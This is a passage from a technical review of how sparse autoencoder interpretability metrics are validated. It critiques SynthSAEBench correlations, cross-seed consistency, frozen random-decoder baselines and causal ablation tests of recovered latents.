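Chanin repeated the test on three variants of SynthSAEBench. One multiplies all firing probabilities by 0.5, another multiplies them by 1.5, and the third makes the spread of the coefficients 2.5 times as large. Each variant has only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with matched cosine across the trained SAEs, using k = 16 for sparse probing on single features and N = 10 for SCR.

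| Synthetic model | Trained SAEs | Sparse probing | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| Half the firing probabilities | 5 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| 1.5 times the firing probabilities | 5 | +1.00 | −0.10 |
| Wider spread of coefficients | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |

Chanin treats SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 as a major failure, too large to blame on the choice of tasks. But each correlation is based on only five SAEs. With five items, a rank correlation of +0.90 means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, and the correlation between random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5. If SCR's true correlation were 0.65 everywhere, a panel of five would still give −0.10 or less about one time in ten, and with three panels there were three chances of such a result.

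Sparse probing swings just as far, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to matched cosine not rising steadily with L0 in that variant and doesn't count it as a failure. This explanation is weak, since a proxy for recovery should track it when it falls as well as when it rises. Sparse probing holds up better once the comparison includes the oracle and the broken SAEs. Its correlation is then at least 0.58 on all four synthetic models, while SCR's drops to 0.13 on one. So sparse probing separates working SAEs from broken ones fairly reliably, but the evidence that it can rank working ones is weaker.

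Some probing tasks serve as a negative control by testing for features outside the 4,096 most frequent. Chanin assumes the SAEs don't track these features, so accuracy on them shouldn't rise with matched cosine. With the oracle and broken SAEs included, the correlation between accuracy and matched cosine was 0.23 on the standard model and 0.13 with half the firing probabilities, but 0.73 with 1.5 times the firing probabilities and 0.67 with the wider spread. Chanin argues that the untracked features fire more often in the last two models, so a classifier can detect them through related latents. This can't be right for the wider spread, which adds no firings and sets a few coefficients to zero. The control also depends on using the 4,096 most frequent features as the answer list. An SAE need not learn exactly those features, and a better one might carry more information about the rest.

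### Patterns that appear on both sides

A metric or method that does well on planted data may still do badly on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over, because SynthSAEBench reproduces five patterns that researchers have seen in language-model SAEs:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- Supervised classifiers beat SAE latents at detecting features.
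- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Some of these patterns are weak evidence for this particular generator. Latents that fire more often will usually gain recall and lose precision on any data. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also tied in the log-uniform benchmark of Korznikov and colleagues, which has no trees or correlations. The Matryoshka pattern is more distinctive, but it seems to depend on the training recipe too, since Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench.

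The evidence is also somewhat circular, and agreement between SAEBench and SynthSAEBench doesn't rule out an error common to both. The language-model evidence that Matryoshka finds better features comes largely from SAEBench, and the best evidence that SAEBench's sparse probing measures feature quality comes from SynthSAEBench.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did match a few measurable quantities. Their samples have about the same average length as activations in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They also estimate that their planted directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But a generator can match the overlap and still be wrong about the number of features by a factor of a thousand, because overlap changes little with that number. By the formula √(2 ln N / D), the typical nearest-neighbour cosine in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions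 is 0.13 for a billion random directions and 0.11 for a million.

Doubts also remain about feature frequencies and about whether every feature is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model.

### Agreement between training runs

Cross-seed consistency, the agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds, might substitute for recovery on real models. Choi and colleagues compared consistency with true recovery in their 16 synthetic settings and found correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients.

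These figures pool settings where recovery is nearly perfect with settings where it is near chance, so the relationship may be much weaker among SAEs of similar quality. Choi and colleagues say that consistency doesn't establish recovery.

A short calculation shows why the two usually go together. Suppose a latent has a cosine of c with the planted direction in each of two runs, and the errors in the two runs are unrelated. In a high-dimensional space, the two latents then have a cosine of about c² with each other, which is about 0.85 when c is 0.92.

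On four real vision and language models, the directions ConSDL found agreed at 0.84 on average. Choi and colleagues point out that this consistency is below ConSDL's recovery on synthetic data and suggest that real activations are more complicated. That may be so, but comparing consistency with recovery exaggerates the gap, because two runs with a recovery of 0.92 would agree at about 0.84.

The calculation fails when runs share their errors. If every run merges "dog" and "golden retriever" into one latent, the runs agree perfectly on a direction that nobody planted. The generator in this experiment has no hierarchy, so little in its data would lead SAEs to make the same mistake in every run. If a researcher fixed the decoder to the same random directions in every run, consistency would be 1 even though the SAE had learned no directions.

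Two runs that had both found the true directions would have to agree, so low consistency is good evidence against recovery, but high consistency is much weaker evidence for it.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the proxies on real models from the other side, by checking whether SAEs with random parts also score well. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder can move them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. These are the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where causal editing is the RAVEL score:

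| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each metric. Across two language models and two SAE variants, the trained SAE had a statistically significant lead in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

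The comparison is also informative only if the metric uses the random part. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, so the frozen decoder's score of 0.69 shows that its trained encoder works. The frozen encoder is the fair baseline. It scores 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.72 for the trained SAE, which is still 62% of the way from guessing to the trained score. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some random ones will correlate with almost any concept.

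The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any one feature, while the best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a latent almost certainly can't pass a recovery threshold of 0.8, but it can still learn a good deal. The decoder's success at causal editing shows that useful edits don't require accurate directions, so successful editing doesn't prove recovery.

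The causal editing scores from the other two layers are not very informative. The RAVEL score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The random baselines nearly match the trained SAEs because editing with any of these SAEs changes little.

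The paper's argument that TopK's lead on planted data is an artifact relies on the same metrics, so these results weaken it too. If the metrics can barely separate trained SAEs from partly random ones, they could also fail to reflect a real advantage in recovery. It would be useful to train the frozen baselines on SynthSAEBench, where their true recovery can be measured, and see which proxies rank them correctly.

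### Whether a recovered feature controls the output

A latent can point in the right direction and still play no part in how the SAE represents the feature. Bal tested for this in the small network with 32 features and eight dimensions. For each feature the network had stored, Bal found the latent with the highest absolute cosine and intervened on it in two ways. For ablation, Bal presented the feature alone, switched the latent off and measured how much the network's output for that feature dropped. For steering, Bal presented inputs without the feature, forced the latent on and measured how much that output rose. Bal then divided each change by the average change in the other outputs to calculate the intervention's specificity.

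| | TopK, 4 active latents | TopK, 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered at a cosine of 0.9 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires for the feature | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

Most recovered latents control their feature. According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of recovered features in the worse SAE have no causal effect. That figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 best matches had no effect, and it includes matches that didn't pass the recovery threshold. The SAE had recovered only about 11% of the features, or two or three of the 22, so most of those 17 can't have been recovered features.

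The five inert matches in the table all have the same cause. The network stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. In the better SAE, for example, one latent fires every time feature 1 is present and never fires for feature 8, which points the other way. Its absolute cosine with feature 8 is 0.9997, so feature 8 counts as recovered. A signed cosine would have rejected all five matches without any intervention.

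These latents can still be useful. When Bal forced the same latent to a negative value, which the SAE would never produce by itself, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. A researcher could use this latent to steer feature 8 but not to monitor it.

Among latents that do fire, cosine tracked ablation specificity well in the better SAE (correlation 0.86) but much less closely in the worse one (0.47), so it was less reliable where checking mattered more. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Bal tested features only one at a time.

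Researchers can also run causal tests on language models, but they have to supply the concepts themselves. Bal wrote eight positive and eight negative prompts for each of 83 concepts and used the difference between their average activations in GPT-2 Small as a stand-in for the planted direction. Even with the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. With so few matches, that result is compatible with a true failure rate from below 1% to nearly 60%. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, so switching off a typical matched latent affected its own concept hardly more than the others. The latents may be poor, or the directions estimated from 16 prompts may have led to the wrong matches. Without planted features, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.
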